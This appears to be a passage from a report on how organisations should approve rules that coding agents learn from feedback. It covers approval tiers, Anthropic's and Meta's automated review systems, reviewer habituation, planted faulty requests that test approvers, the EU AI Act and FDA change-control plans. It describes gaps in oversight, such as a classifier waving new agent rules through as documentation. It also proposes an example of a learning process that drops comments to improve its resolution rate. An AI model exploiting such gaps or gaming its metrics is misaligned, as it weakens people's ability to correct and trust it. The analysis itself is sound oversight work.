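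A bad rule repeats its error in every session it applies to. Deleting it is quick once somebody notices the problem, but the code that copied the error and the habits colleagues picked up from it remain. A lack of complaints doesn't mean that people agree with a rule. Developers left most of CodeRabbit's comments unanswered, whatever they thought of them, and people are even less likely to complain about a rule that makes an agent say less.

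Some rough arithmetic helps to decide between the two. Suppose a proposed rule is good with probability g. A good rule saves b minutes a week, while a bad one wastes h minutes a week for D weeks until someone removes it. Asking first takes c minutes of people's time, delays the rule by A weeks and stops a share s of the bad rules. It is worthwhile when

(1 − g) × s × h × D > g × b × A + c

Suppose 80% of proposals are good, approvers stop 70% of the bad ones, and approval takes a week. A bad naming rule might waste 30 minutes a week for two weeks, and a good one might save 30 minutes a week. If approval takes 15 minutes of work, requiring it prevents 8 minutes of waste on average but loses 39 to approval work and delay. A bad payment rule might waste 600 minutes a week for eight weeks, and a good one might save 60 minutes a week. If approval takes an hour of work, requiring it prevents 672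 minutes of waste on average and loses 108. The formula leaves out good rules that approvers wrongly reject and damage that remains after someone removes a bad rule.

Even if a company's agents write too much code for people to read, people can still read every rule the agents learn. Cursor's figures work out at 0.4 learned rules per repository, so a company with 40 repositories would have 16. If two people each spent half an hour on every rule, the review would take 16 person-hours.

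### Tiers and the weekly load

The payments company could assign approvals by how far a lesson reaches and how easily people can notice and undo a mistake:

| Treatment | Lessons | Example | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trial | Preferences in one repository, with visible effects | Name test files after the module they test | The rule lapses after four weeks |
| One approval | Rules about how code behaves in one repository, or preferences for one team | Log failed image uploads on the website | The rule stays inactive |
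| At least two approvals | Rules about money or security, rules for several teams, and changes to a filter or weights | PAY-07 | The rule stays inactive |
| No change through feedback | Permissions, security checks, test reports and the approval process | Let the coding agent merge its own work | The limit stays in force |

In an automatic trial, a new rule takes effect immediately but lapses unless a code owner confirms it. This gives the company the speed of automatic activation without treating silence as approval. Only new rules lapse this way, so PAY-07 stays in force if nobody responds at its end date. Changes to a filter need two approvals, even in one repository, because authors can't complain about comments they never see.

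A busy week might look like this:

| Task | Requests | People per request | Minutes per person | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or drop a trial rule | 7 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Give one approval | 4 | 1 | 15 | 60 |
| Give two approvals | 1 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Judge a planted faulty request | 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |

The total is 176 minutes, or about half an hour for each of six approvers. Reviewing 100 pull requests at 20 minutes each would take 33 hours.

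The planted request contains a deliberate fault to test whether approvers are paying attention. For example, it could be PAY-07 without its exception for exchange rates. The software must block the request from taking effect even if someone approves it. If approvers often miss the fault, or the queue grows, the software should propose fewer rules, because asking people to read faster would defeat the purpose of the review.

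### Risk tiers at Anthropic

The Claude Code team at Anthropic already uses tiers for code changes. Claude writes about 90% of the product's code, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang, and the team's goal is to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author. Every pull request first goes through tests, an AI review and a separate security review, and open findings block the merge. A classifier then assigns the risk, as @IT summarises:

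| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag (a switch that turns a feature on or off) | None |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as the cache, the automatic updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can require approval from another person even when the tier doesn't. The team is right to treat system prompts as sensitive, because the model receives them in every session, much like learned rules. But a company that copies these tiers should check how its classifier treats AGENTS.md. Because that is also a text file, the classifier could misclassify a new rule as documentation and let it through without any approval.

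From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. If the volume had exactly doubled and the revert rate had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The revert rate also may not include every fault, because the team can turn off a faulty feature with its flag instead of reverting the code. The team invested in its automated checks as well, so we can't conclude from these figures that removing human approvals was harmless.

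The team acknowledges that it has no circuit breaker that would require more approvals when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they merge more changes without human involvement. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight. About 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging had been in the code since the first round. After the team changed its rules for repeated reviews, the share of pull requests that passed in one round rose from 65% to 78%.

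The team also accepts that none of its members has a complete mental model of Claude Code, and thinks nobody needs one. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that practitioners are testing that claim. The claim may hold for routine code changes, since Claude can explain the code on request. But somebody who approves a rule has to think of where it shouldn't apply. A person who doesn't know that the company fetches exchange rates, for example, won't ask whether the rule should apply to them.

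Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an internal system that approves clean code itself and blocks merges when it finds serious problems. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* presents a more cautious product, which comments on code but leaves approval to people.

### Approving the source of a change at Meta

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that can approve and merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It illustrates the difference between approving an output and approving a process. Some changes at Meta come from programs that make a fully specified mechanical edit in many files. People approve the program once, and RADAR accepts its changes without an AI review of each. Changes written by a language model vary, so RADAR checks every one with a risk score and an AI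 review.

Some of these changes come from runbooks, which are prepared instructions for one type of task. A runbook must have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days and must have had few reverts and few rejections by people. RADAR also limits how many changes a runbook may merge in a day, and raises the limit for runbooks with a good record. After an approval, RADAR waits a set time so that a person can still reject the change.

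The payments company could adopt the track record and the daily limit for software that proposes rules. The waiting period is less suitable because silence would count as agreement.

RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. These were reverted about a third as often as other changes and caused incidents about a fiftieth as often. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they would probably cause less trouble even if its review did nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign changes at random. They also report that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by more than 330%, which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

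### Do agents make human inspection unnecessary?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that companies should stop requiring human review for most code changes. He thinks agents can find defects, enforce standards and share knowledge more cheaply than people. He argues that people approve agents' code because it looks right and passes the tests, and that the review queue grows as agents write more. He proposes having an independent agent review each change, with people reviewing only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that needs a legally accountable person.

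Parts of his evidence are weak. He supports the claim about careless approvals with a 2015 paper, written long before coding agents existed. He calls agents' reviews deterministic, but a language model can comment differently on the same change each time. He also relies on SWE-bench, although project maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed its tests.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* has better evidence, and some of it supports him. Its benchmark contains human-confirmed bugs from 98 open-source repositories. Claude Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that the original review had missed and people found only after the merge. It identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had found before the merge, so it missed about a fifth of those. Both figures count only its top five comments. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company code, where agents more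 often needed knowledge from outside the change.

These numbers may soon be out of date, because the best overall result rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. They also measure only recall, and only for bugs that somebody eventually found.

Monperrus recommends using several independent agents to catch what one misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested four reviewers from three model families on five functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the function's subject was. In an earlier experiment, Claude reviewed a rate-interpolation function five times. Each time it raised a concern about sorting, missed the wrong interpolation method and declared the code correct. Five functions are too few to estimate a general failure rate, but extra reviewers may add little if none of them has the requirement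 to check the code against.

Experienced developers disagree too. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who still reviews every line and another who hardly reads code any more.

The dispute matters less for lessons than for code. A proposed rule is a new requirement, and Monperrus himself leaves to people any change whose correctness depends on requirements that agents haven't seen. Even if agents reviewed every line of code at the payments company, somebody would still have to decide how long customers should wait between retries.

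### How carefully people approve

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 professional developers complete 72 reviews of small programs with planted faults. The developers started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a GPT-4 review, which had found 42% of the faults on average. For the rest, they started from a review that identified every fault and were told that a machine had written it.

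With GPT-4's review, developers found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as without help. They reported more problems (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 mentioned, commenting on 371 different lines across all the reviews, compared with 484 for developers working alone. Even the perfect review saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment.

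GPT-4 is an old model, and current agents would find more. The study was also small, and its estimate of GPT-4's effect is compatible with anything from halving to doubling the odds of finding a fault. The shift in attention is still a good reason to follow the researchers' suggestion that reviewers submit their own comments before seeing the machine's. Developers may not like this order. In a field experiment at WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found that they generally preferred to get the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

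For PAY-07, the software could show the approver three short pieces of code, one of which fetches exchange rates, and ask which need a saved key. It would show how the agent applied the rule only after the approver had answered. If the approver's answers differ from the agent's, either the rule's wording is unclear or one of them got the standard wrong.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories declined over the period, and the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. The study attributes the change to habit. That is plausible, but reviewers may also have learned which tasks an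 agent does well, and size is a crude measure of difficulty.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a wider decline in human review comments across open-source AI projects. By June 2026, people wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Some pull request authors may not have disclosed their use of AI, and reviewing agents may have made some human comments unnecessary, so fewer comments don't prove that people paid less attention.

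A high approval rate also doesn't show whether people read the requests they approve. According to a post on tianpan.co (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Suppose 5% of the requests were harmful. The overall rate would be 93% if users approved 97% of the harmless requests and 17% of the harmful ones, but also if they approved 93% of each without reading them. An organisation can tell these cases apart by planting harmful requests and measuring how many are approved.

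Another post on tianpan.co (2026) sensibly treats near-instant approvals as a warning sign, but slow approvals aren't proof of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code, some of it labelled as written by a language model. The label led people to spend more time on the code without examining it more closely.

### What EU law requires

The relevant rules in the EU's AI Act on human oversight and continued learning apply only to high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems for listed uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and border control. Most coding agents aren't on the list. Writing code for a credit-scoring product doesn't by itself make the coding agent high-risk, although the product may be. The payments company's reviewing agent could become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate its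 engineers, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output. It generally requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification.

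Article 15(4) covers systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures to address these feedback loops. A coding agent that learns from review comments that its own output prompted has the same problem, even where the law doesn't apply.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The article therefore allows people to approve a range of future changes.

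### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea in more detail for medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to accept predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices. The manufacturer submits a plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it, using the methods described, without a new submission for each. For example, a plan for a hospital monitor might allow retraining that reduces false alarms, provided the monitor still detects as many emergencies.

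The payments company could use the same three parts to approve a process that learns preferences for its website:

| Part | In an FDA plan | For the website repository |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Add or narrow up to five preferences a month about test names and file layout |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release, with criteria for success | Use comments from at least three people. Pass at least 184 of the 200 frozen cases and every case about security. Run a four-week trial. |
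| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Compare each rule with the version before it, and the whole rule set with the unadapted agent |

Suppose the process proposes in June that test files take the name of the module they test. The rule is within the plan and passes the tests, so its trial starts without a new signature. A code owner decides at the end of the trial whether to keep it. In July, the process proposes that the agent stop commenting on concurrency errors because authors ignore those comments. This proposal is outside the plan, so the software must send it to people even if it would raise the resolution rate. In August, a naming rule passes only 181 cases. The process can't activate it, and nobody may lower the limit to 180 without approving a new plan.

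The comparison with medical devices is weak because the FDA is independent of the manufacturer, while the payments company would be approving its own plan. Someone outside the team that runs the process should therefore sign the plan and be able to suspend it. The plan should also expire after a year, because 60 small preferences could together change the agent more than anybody expected when they signed.
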